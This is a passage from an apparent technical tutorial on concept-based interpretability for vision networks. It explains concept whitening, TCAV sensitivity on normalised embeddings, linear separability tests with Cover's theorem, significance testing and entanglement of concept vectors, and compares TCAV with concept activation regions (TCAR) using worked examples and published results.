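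In the example, the variance is 50 along the diagonal and 2 across it. Dividing each diagonal coordinate by its standard deviation, √50 or √2, moves the first two clusters to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The cosine between them is now 0, and a rotation of 45 degrees puts each on its own axis.

Rotating whitened data leaves it whitened, so the third step can use whichever rotation best aligns the axes with the concepts. The axes are perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂ and so on, chosen to maximise the sum, over the concepts, of the average score of concept j's examples along q_j. Most training steps improve the classification with the rotation fixed, and after every 20 batches one step improves the rotation with the network fixed. The concept examples can come from a separate dataset and need no class labels.

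An analyst can add the new layer to a network that is already trained. Chen and colleagues replaced one batch normalisation layer with it and trained for one more pass over the data. They tested this on four networks that classify scenes in the Places365 dataset, using cropped objects from COCO photographs as concepts. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in each network. For example, it rose from 54.7% to 54.9% in ResNet50 and fell from 54.5% to 53.9% in ResNet18.

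For seven concepts in ResNet18, the average cosine between embeddings of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. Relative to the cosines within each concept, it fell from 0.94 to 0.35. When Chen and colleagues instead trained an ordinary network with an extra loss for classifying the concepts, the relative figure fell only to 0.85 and the average cosine stayed at about 0.74. Training a network to distinguish concepts therefore does not by itself make their directions perpendicular.

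They also tested how well each concept's axis ranked images of that concept above images of the other 79 objects. The axes generally did better than TCAV's vectors in unmodified networks. The comparison somewhat disadvantages TCAV, because its classifiers learned to distinguish each concept from random scenes rather than from other cropped objects. In early layers, the axes captured simpler features than the concepts they were named after. In the second layer, the images with the highest "airplane" scores mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background.

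Concept whitening has two drawbacks for explaining an existing model. The results describe the retrained network, which may use concepts differently from the original. The method also forces concepts onto perpendicular axes even if they naturally occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky". Chen and colleagues suggest giving each group of related concepts several axes that may remain correlated.

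### Conceptual sensitivity on the sphere

If a network normalises its embeddings, the usual step along v leads to points that the network cannot produce. For example, moving a unit-norm embedding with a concept score of 0.6 a distance of 0.5 along v raises its score to 1.1, which is impossible for a unit-norm embedding. The new point has a length of √(1 + 0.6 + 0.25) = 1.36, and dividing by this length reduces the score to 0.81.

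For a small step ε from a raw embedding z, the length changes by about ε(v·ẑ). Dividing z + εv by its new length shows that the normalised embedding moves by approximately

(ε/‖z‖)(v − (v·ẑ)ẑ).

The subtraction removes the part of v that points along ẑ, because moving an embedding directly outwards or inwards does not change its direction. What remains is movement along the sphere. In matrix form, the gradient of any function of ẑ with respect to z is

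(1/‖z‖)(I − ẑẑᵀ) × its gradient with respect to ẑ,

where I is the identity matrix. Draganov and colleagues use this formula to explain why training on cosines lengthens embeddings. The gradient is perpendicular to z, so by Pythagoras' theorem a step along it makes z longer.

As an embedding moves along the concept vector v, its normalised concept score rises at a rate of (1 − (v·ẑ)²)/‖z‖. For an embedding of length one, the rate is 1 at a score of 0 but only 0.19 at a score of 0.9. Without normalising, the rate is 1 everywhere.

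The correction can also change conceptual sensitivity. In the earlier CLIP example, with a scale s of 90 and a cosine u_k·v of 0.3 between the class and concept vectors, the sensitivity was s(u_k·v) = 27 for every image. That treats every point in the space as a valid embedding. At a unit-norm embedding, allowing only movement along the sphere gives

s(u_k·v − (u_k·ẑ)(v·ẑ)).

If the image has a cosine of 0.3 with both the class vector and the concept vector, the sensitivity is 90 × (0.3 − 0.09) = 18.9. If both cosines are 0.6, it is 90 × (0.3 − 0.36) = −5.4. In the second case, the image already points closer to the class than v does, so turning it towards the concept turns it away from the class. Because the corrected sensitivity differs between images, the TCAV score can fall between 0 and 1, whereas it must be 0 or 1 when only an affine map follows the layer.

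Such reversals should be uncommon with raw CLIP embeddings. With image–text cosines around 0.3, the subtracted product is about 0.09, and the cosine between two text embeddings is usually much higher. On COCO-QA, Restrepo and colleagues' R value of 0.852 for text implies an average cosine of 0.73. The correction matters more after centring, which removes much of the similarity between text embeddings.

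### Centring before or after normalising

The order of centring and normalising can affect whether images stay separable. The four embeddings at the start of this section have an average of (2.5, 0). Subtracting it first changes their first entries to −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Normalising then puts the plain images at (−1, 0) and the striped ones at (1, 0), so they remain separable. Normalising first makes all four embeddings identical, so subtracting their average leaves only zeros.

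Centring first can thus preserve information about length, but the result depends on which images enter the average. If ten striped images, rather than one, had the embedding (4, 0), the average would be about (3.5, 0), and the striped image at (3, 0) would be normalised to the same point as the plain images. A few very long embeddings can also pull the average towards themselves. When an embedding is close to the average, normalising stretches it to length one and amplifies any noise that determined its direction.

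Normalising embeddings before averaging them gives each one equal weight. This suits models like CLIP, which was trained using only the directions of embeddings. But subtracting the average m from unit-norm embeddings leaves vectors of different lengths, so the scores are no longer cosines unless the analyst normalises again.

Without the second normalisation, centring lowers every image's score for a given concept by the same amount, v·m, so the ranking of the images stays the same. But v·m differs between concepts, so centring can change which concept scores highest in a given image.

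In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other and assigned each image to the class with the closest description. Averaged over ten datasets, accuracy rose with small shifts and fell with larger ones. The larger shifts favoured some class descriptions, and too many images were assigned to those classes.

*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) compared several corrections on five models whose text embeddings already had unit norm. Subtracting the mean embedding and normalising again improved the average benchmark score by 0.03 to 0.59 percentage points, and the model with the most crowded embeddings gained the most. Subtracting the mean without normalising again changed the scores by between −0.14 and 0.07 points. Full whitening made every model worse, by 0.64 to 5.18 points.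 Chen and colleagues' networks may have avoided this loss because the other layers could adapt to the whitened embeddings during the extra training.

For images, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, centre and whiten CLIP embeddings before normalising them, so that the directions with the most variation do not dominate the angles. Their model detected unusual images better, but it also represents the embeddings as a mixture of many clusters, so the improvement cannot be attributed solely to centring and whitening before normalising.

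Images and texts occupy different regions of CLIP's embedding space, so concept vectors from text need a separate average subtracted. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) subtracts one average from the image embeddings and another from the concept vectors, then normalises both.

For an ordinary classifier, where length may matter, centring before normalising is safer. For a model trained on cosines, it makes more sense to normalise, centre and normalise again. In either case, the analyst should compute the average on a fixed reference set, apply the same steps to new inputs, and fit v to the processed embeddings. A vector fitted to raw embeddings may no longer separate the concept once the angles have changed.

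## Testing whether a concept is linearly separable

Two finite sets of embeddings are linearly separable if and only if their convex hulls have no point in common. The convex hull of a set of embeddings is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In general, it consists of every weighted average of the embeddings whose weights are at least zero and add up to 1.

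To see why, suppose v·z > b for every striped embedding and v·z < b for every plain one. A weighted average of numbers above b is also above b, so the whole striped hull lies on one side of the hyperplane. The plain hull lies on the other side, so the hulls cannot intersect.

Suppose the hulls do not meet. Let p in the striped hull and q in the plain hull be the closest pair of points. The hyperplane that bisects the segment from p to q at right angles separates the hulls, because if the striped hull reached it, that hull would contain a point closer to q than p is. The hyperplane's margin, half the distance from p to q, is the largest possible.

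For example, let three striped images have the embeddings (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and let two plain ones have (1, 1) and (5, 5). The sets have different averages, but they are not separable, because

(1, 1) = ½(0, 0) + ¼(4, 0) + ¼(0, 4).

The weights ½, ¼ and ¼ prove that no separating line exists, so there is no need to try any more lines.

### Checking the criterion by computer

A linear program can find numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. With the same labels y_i of +1 and −1 as before, the program looks for weights w and a threshold t such that

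y_i(w·z_i − t) ≥ 1 for every example i.

Any separating hyperplane satisfies these inequalities once its weights and threshold are multiplied by a large enough number, so a solution exists exactly when the sets are separable. A hard-margin support vector machine has the same constraints and finds the shortest w that meets them. If there is no solution, many linear programming solvers return weights on the examples that identify a point shared by the two convex hulls. The examples with nonzero weight form a group that cannot be separated. In d dimensions, every inseparable set contains an inseparable group of at most d + 2 examples.

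Training an ordinary linear classifier is a less complete test. A training accuracy of 100% proves that the examples are separable, but a lower accuracy does not prove that they are inseparable. The optimiser may have stopped too early, or a penalty on large weights may have made the total loss lower with a few errors than with a perfect fit.

### Why random labels can be separable too

Separating the training examples may not be evidence that the concept is linearly separable. With N examples in d dimensions, the N equations w·z_i − t = y_i have d + 1 unknowns. If N is at most d + 1 and the embeddings are affinely independent, the equations have a solution for any labels, so a hyperplane can separate the examples however they are labelled.

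Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 covers larger sets as well. Let L(N, d) be the number of ways to label N points in d dimensions so that a hyperplane separates the two labels. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives

2 [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

as an upper limit, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The limit is exact for points in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to d + 1 points in a hyperplane. For hyperplanes through the origin, the sum stops at d − 1, as in the version in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023). Allowing a threshold has the same effect as adding one dimension, as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) notes.

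Four points in a plane have 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give opposite corners the same label.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's proof, which adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in either one or two ways. It extends in two ways if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for L(N, d−1) labellings. Therefore

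L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1).

For 100 points in general position in 2,000 dimensions, the sum includes every term from C(99, 0) to C(99, 99). These add up to 2⁹⁹, so all 2¹⁰⁰ labellings are separable. Even if an analyst labelled the images at random, some hyperplane would separate the two classes.

Separability becomes informative with enough examples. In 2,000 dimensions, over 99.9% of labellings of 3,800 points are separable, but only half are for 4,002 points and about 0.1% for 4,200. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) similarly derives that, for hyperplanes through the origin, the expected maximum number of separable points with random labels is twice the dimension.

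Real embeddings may not be in general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls general position a weak condition because it holds with probability 1 for several random distributions of points. But Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, argue that it usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They show that the number of points at which most labellings stop being separable then depends on the dimensions these structures span, not on the embedding's total number of dimensions.

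If the 100 embeddings were in general position within a 20-dimensional subspace, only about one labelling in a billion would be separable. The analyst can check the dimension by subtracting the average embedding and computing the rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. If the rank is N − 1 for N embeddings, every labelling is separable. Even slight noise can produce this rank, but random labels may then be separable only with a tiny margin.

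### A good separator can follow the wrong feature

*Probing the Probes* studied 148 objects, such as buildings, dogs and cars, in a late layer of ResNet50. At the usual image size, this layer's output has 100,352 entries, so the perfect separation of the 100 training images per concept is unsurprising. The average accuracy of 81% on 200 new images per concept is more informative, since random labels would give about 50%.

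To find out what the classifiers had learned, the study trained a second classifier for each concept without images of the concept. For "horse", it ran the original classifier on new images without horses and collected 50 that the classifier mistook for horses. It then trained the second classifier to separate these false positives from other images without horses. When tested on real images of their concepts, the second classifiers were almost as good as the originals, with an average accuracy of 74%. The vectors of a concept's two classifiers had an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

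The study concludes that much of the original classifiers' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, such as pasture in pictures of horses. The false positives do not fully establish this, because they were selected using the original classifier. If it misclassified cows as horses, the second classifier may have learned the shape of large animals, which is legitimately useful for recognising a horse. Some similarity between the two vectors is also inevitable, since all the false positives lie on the same side of the original hyperplane.

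A test with replaced backgrounds gives stronger evidence. The study kept each object but put it in front of a random image that did not contain the concept:

| How the vector was fitted | Accuracy, original backgrounds | Accuracy, replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83% | 55% |
| Logistic regression, pooled | 85% | 57% |
| Difference of averages | 80% | 54% |
| Object outlines | 63% | 59% |
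| Object outlines, pooled | 73% | 61% |

"Pooled" means each channel has the same weight at every position in the image. The vectors in the last two rows were trained so that the positions contributing to the score match the object's outline.

Logistic regression lost nearly all its advantage over guessing when the background no longer helped. Pasted objects look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop, but the outline-based vectors lost much less on the same images. A vector can therefore separate "horse" well in ordinary photographs while relying mostly on the background. If a network's logit for a class rises along that vector, the analyst cannot tell whether the network is responding to horses or to grass.

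### Held-out accuracy and shuffled labels

An analyst should run the remaining checks in the order given, starting with held-out accuracy. Images from the same video or patient should stay together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the classifier may recognise the source instead of the concept.

An accuracy of 81% on 200 test images has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Even a perfect result on 200 images shows only that the true error rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence, so no test set can prove separability for all inputs. Errors on new images show that this hyperplane fails, but another hyperplane might still separate the classes. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that CAV classifiers typically have accuracies of 80% to 95%, and its main experiments focus on vectors with at least 90% accuracy.

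The analyst can check whether any hyperplane separates the concept by running the linear program on the training and test examples together. If the program has no solution and the labels are correct, the concept is not linearly separable in that layer. A solution is informative only when there are many examples. For instance, pooled ResNet50 embeddings have 2,048 entries, so half of all random labellings of 4,098 examples could be separable.

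The next check is to shuffle the training labels at random, refit the classifier and evaluate it on the same test images with their true labels. Training accuracy will often still be 100%, which confirms that it is uninformative. Test accuracy should vary around 50%, and the spread shows how high it can get by chance. If none of 99 shuffles reaches the accuracy obtained with the real labels, the p-value is 0.01. The embeddings then contain some information related to the labels, but that information could still be about the pasture rather than the concept.

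### TCAV's significance test

Kim and colleagues test the TCAV scores from their repeated runs rather than the accuracy. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and they halve the usual significance threshold to correct for testing two hypotheses. In their experiments, this removed some misleading results, such as a high score for "dotted" in zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet.

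With enough runs, the test can detect effects too small to matter. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is 4.5 standard errors from 0.5 after 500 runs, which is clearly significant, but only 0.6 standard errors from it after ten runs.

A more serious problem is that every run uses the same concept images. Suppose the "concept" is 50 arbitrary photographs, and each run compares them with 50 new ones. If a layer's sensitivity is the same for every input and the CAV is the difference of averages, the sensitivity is positive whenever the average of the 50 fixed photographs lies further along the gradient than the average of the new ones.

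The fixed average will usually differ somewhat from the true mean by chance. Let Z be this difference along the gradient, in standard errors. If the averages are normally distributed, a fraction Φ(Z) of the runs gives a positive sensitivity, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since Z is a standard normal variable, this fraction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, any fraction outside roughly 0.45 to 0.55 is significant, so about 90% of such meaningless concepts would pass the significance test.

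Real layers and classifiers are more complicated than those in the calculation, so the true rate may be quite different. But the calculation shows that consistency across random images is not evidence that the concept images have anything in common.

Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the concept's TCAV scores with those of vectors fitted between pairs of random image sets, using Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances. This helps when the scores for random vectors are not centred on 0.5, but the concept's runs still share the same concept images. A better control would treat many arbitrary image sets as concepts, keep each set fixed across its own runs, and check whether the real concept's average score is more extreme than theirs.

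In their melanoma experiment, the TCAV score depended little on separability. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and fitted vectors for medical concepts, such as irregular streaks, against random images. The classifiers that produced these vectors were only 50% to 65% accurate, but many concepts had consistent TCAV scores across layers. These scores also looked similar to those from more accurate vectors.

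### A nonlinear classifier for comparison

If the linear classifier's accuracy is low, the analyst can train a nonlinear one, such as a small neural network or a kernel classifier, on the same examples. The analyst should test both on the same images and count the images that only one of them classifies correctly. Suppose that, out of 200 images, 24 are classified correctly only by the nonlinear classifier and 8 only by the linear one. The nonlinear classifier is then 8 percentage points more accurate, and the probability of a split at least this uneven between two equally accurate classifiers is 0.7%.

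If the nonlinear classifier clearly performs better, this suggests that the layer contains information about the concept that no single direction captures. It does not show that the network uses this information, because a flexible classifier may compute something that the network never does. If the nonlinear classifier does not perform better, this is only weak evidence of linear separability when examples are scarce, since a flexible classifier can overfit. *Probing the Probes* did not include a nonlinear classifier, so its classifiers' errors on new images could come from a curved boundary, too few examples or information missing from the layer.

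### Entanglement with other concepts

A concept's vector is entangled with another concept if it also separates examples of that other concept. To detect entanglement, Nicolson and colleagues fit several vectors per concept and computed the average cosine similarity between the vectors for each pair of concepts. They tested this on Elements, a set of artificial images that each show four coloured and textured shapes. In one version, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the average cosine was slightly positive. When red and triangles always occurred together, the vectors for the two concepts were almost as similar as repeated fits of a single concept.

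Entanglement also affected TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers when colours and shapes were independent. When only triangles could be red, "red" also scored highly. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so probably did not use colour. But a network could use red as extra evidence for a triangle and still recognise triangles of other colours. Testing the network on red striped squares would show whether it does this.

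Concepts that exclude each other often have negative cosines. A vector for "red" may therefore also mean "not blue" and "not green".

The choice of negative examples can also make concept vectors similar. In the melanoma experiment, Nicolson and colleagues also fitted vectors for the medical concepts using images in which doctors had marked the feature as absent as the negative examples. Concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, then often had the most similar vectors. They suspect this happened because such pairs had the same negative images.

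A short calculation supports this explanation. Let a and b be the averages of two concepts' examples and c the average of their shared negatives, all measured from the same true mean. If the three averages contain only independent noise of equal size, the dot product (a − c)·(b − c) is about ‖c‖², and each difference has a squared length of about 2‖c‖². The cosine between the two differences is therefore about 0.5, even though the concepts have nothing in common. Using separate negative images for each concept avoids this.

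Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to remove entanglement by fitting all the vectors together. They start from the Pattern-CAV loss and add a penalty, which for unit vectors is

α × the sum of the squared cosines between different concepts.

For 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities, this made the vectors almost perpendicular and only slightly reduced their average ability to rank images with the attribute above images without it. That ability improved for "pale skin" and declined for "young". Very large values of α made the vectors perpendicular but much worse at recognising their concepts.

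The new perpendicular vectors were also more precise for editing images. In a generative model that turns embeddings back into pictures, moving along the original "necktie" vector added a tie but also a moustache and glasses, while moving along the perpendicular vector added mainly the tie. Another experiment used a network that had learned to recognise blond hair from timestamps. Removing the original timestamp direction from its embeddings clearly reduced accuracy on normal photographs, whereas removing the perpendicular direction worked well on photographs with and without timestamps.

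Perpendicular vectors are not always more accurate, however, because the penalty separates concepts even if they share features in the network, as beards and moustaches may. Since the training itself produces small cosines, they are no longer evidence that the concepts are independent. The analyst can instead check whether the "necktie" vector ranks men with moustaches above men without them in pictures where nobody wears a tie.

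### Position and layer

In image networks, a concept vector can also depend on where the concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues arrange the entries of v back into the layer's grid and compute the length of the part at each position. When all the examples had stripes on the left, these lengths were large on the left and almost zero on the right. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors.

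This dependence can help test whether a network responds to position. If the dependence is unintended, the analyst can flip or shift the example images, or use pooled weights.

TCAV scores can differ between layers even when the concept classifiers are highly accurate in all of them. In a ResNet-50, the "striped" classifiers were over 96% accurate in every layer that Nicolson and colleagues tested. The scores from a late layer were evidence that stripes favour "tiger" and "leopard", but the scores from earlier layers showed no such effect. Nicolson and colleagues prove that adding a fixed vector to one layer's activations can always change a later layer's activations by a constant vector only if the map between the layers is affine, apart from a component that repeats each time the vector is added. Layers with ReLU do not generally meet this condition.

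The consistency measure of disagreement between layers is based on how many layers have scores above that of random vectors. It is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. For 16 concepts and six classes, the average was 0.87, but 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less, so in those cases at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

### What low accuracy can mean

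Low held-out accuracy has several possible causes, which call for different responses:

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and nonlinear classifiers stay near 50%, even with more examples | The layer lacks the concept, or the labels are unreliable | Check the labels, then try other layers |
| The nonlinear classifier is clearly better | The concept is encoded nonlinearly | Do not rely on a single vector |
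| Accuracy keeps rising as examples are added | Too few examples | Collect more |
| Accuracy is high for one source of images and low for another | Unrepresentative examples | Vary backgrounds, positions and sources |

A network may lack a concept even if it performs its task well. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) give the example of a driving system that must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, and can choose the right action without distinguishing between the two. They used TCAV to extract concepts from an ordinary neural network trained on artificial traffic scenes. The network's F1 score was 0.93 for actions but only 0.44 for concepts. They note that TCAV can add noise, so the lower score does not prove that the concepts were missing.

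Bad sampling can make a concept appear to be missing. If a fraction q of the negative images contain the concept, even a perfect classifier will have a measured accuracy of only 1 − q/2 on a balanced test set, or 85% at q = 0.3. This is a particular risk when the negatives are chosen at random and the concept is common.

In the melanoma experiment, using images marked "absent" as negatives instead of random images raised the accuracy for medical concepts from 50–65% to 60–75%, with the same network and concept images. For "dark borders", a possible source of error in the diagnosis, flipping the example images also improved accuracy. But the more accurate medical vectors were the ones that made opposite concepts look alike, so Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores.

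## Concepts spread over several clusters

Crabbé and van der Schaar argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that a network can tell tigers, zebras, lions and cows apart perfectly even if no hyperplane separates the striped animals from the plain ones. An accurate network must separate every pair of species linearly at its last hidden layer, but training does not reward it for placing tigers next to zebras.

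### Four species at the corners of a square

Coordinates make the argument easy to check. Suppose the last hidden layer produces two numbers and each species forms a tight cluster:

| Species | Concept | Embedding z | Logit of the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Striped | (1, 1) | z₁ + z₂ |
| Zebra | Striped | (−1, −1) | −z₁ − z₂ |
| Lion | Plain | (1, −1) | z₁ − z₂ |
| Cow | Plain | (−1, 1) | −z₁ + z₂ |

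Each cluster has a logit of 2 for its own species and at most 0 for the others, so the network makes no mistakes. A line can also separate any one species from the other three, such as z₁ + z₂ = 1 for tigers.

No line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, because the convex hulls of the two groups are the diagonals of the square, which cross at the origin.

Normalising does not help, because all four embeddings have length √2 and dividing by it only shrinks the square, whose diagonals still cross. Centring changes nothing because the average is already the origin. Whitening changes nothing because the two entries are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

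TCAV still returns a score for these data, but the score depends on the mix of animals in the analyst's examples. Suppose 60% of the striped examples are tigers and 40% are zebras. Their average embedding is (0.2, 0.2), and the average of the plain examples lies on the other, perpendicular diagonal. If the concept vector is the difference of these averages, it has a positive dot product with the gradient of the tiger logit, (1, 1), and a negative one with the gradient of the zebra logit, (−1, −1). The TCAV score for stripes is then 1 for tigers and 0 for zebras. With 40% tigers and 60% zebras, the two scores swap. Drawing new plain images never changes the signs, so either result would pass Kim and colleagues' significance test.

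No single vector can raise both the tiger and zebra logits, because their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Adding stripes moves a lion by (0, 2) to the tiger cluster and a cow by (0, −2) to the zebra cluster.

### When the counterexample applies

Swapping the zebra and cow clusters removes the problem. The second entry is then 1 for striped animals and −1 for plain ones, and the first entry distinguishes cats from hoofed animals. Adding stripes to a lion or a cow changes its embedding by (0, 2). The network classifies the species equally well in both arrangements, so measuring its accuracy is not enough to tell which one it has learned.

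*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* derives the structure of the second arrangement for models that must recognise new combinations of concepts. This structure also makes the fitted vector meaningful. The shortest segment between the two hulls sets the direction of a maximum-margin support vector machine. When the data contain every combination and the concepts change the embedding at right angles to one another, that segment equals the change that the concept itself causes. Here the hulls are the top and bottom edges of the square, and the shortest segments between them are vertical.

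The counterexample also depends on having few dimensions. If a third entry moved the zebra cluster even slightly out of the plane, the four clusters would be affinely independent and a hyperplane could separate any grouping of them, though perhaps with a tiny margin. The same can hold for k tight clusters in any layer with at least k − 1 dimensions. For narrower layers, Cover's theorem gives the number of groupings a hyperplane can separate when the cluster centres are in general position. With ten centres in five dimensions, that number is 764 out of 1,024, or about 75%.

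Concepts that several classes share should therefore be hardest to separate linearly in layers with few entries relative to the number of classes. A last hidden layer with 2,048 entries is more than large enough for a linear classifier to separate 200 tight clusters. If the classifier fails there, it is more likely because the clusters are wide or the concept varies within each class.

### Concept activation regions

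Crabbé and van der Schaar replace linear separability with a weaker condition they call concept smoothness. It must be possible to divide the space into two regions, one where examples with the concept greatly outnumber those without it and one where the reverse is true. Two nearby points in a densely populated part of the space must lie in the same region. The first region, called the concept activation region (CAR), may consist of several separate pieces.

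To find such a region, they measure closeness with a kernel κ, a function that is larger for points that are closer together. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

κ(z, z′) = exp(−γ²‖z − z′‖²),

where γ determines how quickly the value falls with distance. The concept density at z is

ρ(z) = average of κ(z, z_i) over the examples with the concept − average of κ(z, z_i) over the examples without it.

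The density is positive where examples with the concept are closer or more numerous. For the four species with γ = 1, it simplifies to

ρ(z) = 2 exp(−z₁² − z₂² − 2) sinh(2z₁) sinh(2z₂).

The function sinh(x) has the same sign as x, so the density is positive exactly where z₁ and z₂ have the same sign. The striped region therefore consists of the upper right and lower left quarters of the plane, which contain the tigers and the zebras.

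Computing the density requires comparing z with every example. For classification, Crabbé and van der Schaar instead fit a support vector machine with the same kernel. It assigns z to the region if

Σ α_i y_i κ(z, z_i) + β > 0,

where y_i is the usual label of +1 or −1, β is a constant, and the fit chooses weights α_i that are zero for many examples. They recommend the Gaussian kernel as often the best choice, and found that accuracy on their handwritten-digit concepts stopped improving beyond about 200 examples of each kind.

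They also prove that rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole space does not change explanations based on a kernel of distances, which is a sensible requirement. A TCAV score based on the difference of averages also meets it, because the gradient and the concept vector rotate together, so this property does not favour regions over vectors.

### TCAR measures location and TCAV measures response

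The TCAR score is the fraction of a class's inputs whose embeddings lie in the concept activation region. In the example, the score is 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows. These scores don't depend on the mixture of striped animals the analyst collected, as long as both species are well represented.

A TCAR score, like a TCAV score, is a fraction of a class's inputs, but it measures where the class lies in the chosen layer rather than how the output responds to a small step. Computing it requires neither a gradient nor a logit, so randomizing the weights of every later layer would not change it.

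The two scores can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Suppose nearly all cow photographs show grass, and the layer encodes grass, but the cow logit does not depend on it. The TCAR score for grass and cows is close to 1, while every sensitivity is zero and the TCAV score is 0. Conversely, if 5% of the photographs of a bird species show a red crest, and a red crest always raises that species' logit, the TCAR score should be about 0.05 and the TCAV score 1. Someone auditing a model for reliance on a protected attribute or an artefact needs to know how the logit responds to it, so a TCAR score cannot replace a TCAV score there.

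An appendix to *Concept Activation Regions* describes a way to measure response with a curved boundary. The gradient of the density ρ serves as a local concept vector, which can vary between embeddings, and its dot product with the gradient of h_k gives a local conceptual sensitivity. If κ(z, z′) is the ordinary dot product z·z′, the gradient of ρ is z̄₊ − z̄₋ everywhere, so the method reduces to the difference of averages.

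With the Gaussian kernel, the local sensitivity to stripes is about 0.07 for both the tiger logit at (1, 1) and the zebra logit at (−1, −1), a result no single vector could produce. But the density measures closeness to the examples, not the strength of the concept. For a tiger at (2, 2), farther from the plain animals, the sensitivity is −0.27 because any step that raises the tiger logit also moves away from the known tigers. A negative local sensitivity may thus only mean that an image is unusual.

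Crabbé and van der Schaar also use the density ρ to find which parts of an input matter for a concept, by applying standard feature-importance methods to ρ instead of to a class output. For handwritten digits, the resulting maps for "loop" and "curvature" had a correlation of 0.71, as one would expect from two concepts that involve the same pen strokes.

### The 2022 experiments

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared regions and vectors on three networks:

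- A small convolutional network classified handwritten digits from MNIST. The four concepts were loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature.
- A convolutional network classified heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECG) as normal or abnormal. The four concepts were types of abnormal beat that cardiologists had defined.
- An Inception V3 network identified the 200 bird species in CUB. The 112 concepts were visual attributes such as wing colour.

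For each concept, they fitted both classifiers to 200 positive and 200 negative training examples and tested them on 100 new examples. The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate overall. In the last hidden layer of the bird network, it reached 93% accuracy.

They then computed TCAR and TCAV scores in the last hidden layer for every pair of a class and a concept. As the standard of comparison, they used the true proportion of the class's examples that had the concept, according to human annotations. These are the correlations with that proportion:

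| Data | Pairs of class and concept | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ECG | 8 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CUB | 22,400 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV missed some associations, such as curvature in the digit 2, and reported others that do not exist, such as yellow wings in American crows. When Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the backgrounds of the bird photographs, the correlation for TCAR fell only from 0.86 to 0.82.

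### Is the comparison fair to TCAV?

The comparison is not a fair test of TCAV's purpose, because the standard is the quantity that TCAR estimates. Let p be the proportion of a class that has the concept. Suppose the kernel classifier recognises the concept with probability a when it is present and reports it with probability f when it is absent. If these rates are the same in every class, the expected TCAR score is

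f + (a − f)p.

This is a linear function of p, so its correlation with p is 1, even for a poor classifier with a = 0.6 and f = 0.4. TCAV does not estimate p. Seven of the ten digits have curvature, so more curvature may well raise the probability of 3 or 8 more than that of 2. A low TCAV score for curvature and 2 could then describe the network correctly, even though it counts as a miss when compared with the annotations.

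The choice of layer adds to the disadvantage. At the last hidden layer, a TCAV score based on logits can usually only be 0 or 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the class's probability instead, but with only two classes the restriction remains, because the gradient of the probability is always a positive multiple of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. A score of 0 or 1 cannot reflect that one type of abnormal heartbeat is rarer than another.

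A fair test of TCAV would change the concept in the input and measure how the output responds, as Pahde and colleagues did with pairs of images. To compare the boundary shapes, one could score both the same way, by the fraction of each class that falls on the concept side of the fitted hyperplane or inside the curved region. The published correlations reflect both the difference in boundary shape and the difference in what the scores measure.

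The accuracy results are a fairer comparison, and they show that a flat boundary can be inadequate. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the gap to the smaller number of dimensions in deeper layers. This explanation fits the MNIST network, whose last hidden layer has only five entries for ten digits, but not the bird network, which has 2,048 entries in that layer for 400 training examples. A hyperplane can probably separate those examples, so the linear classifier's errors on new images come from poor generalisation. The size of the gap also depends on the network. When Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated the bird experiment with a ResNet-50, the kernel classifier was 89% accurate and the linear one 87%.

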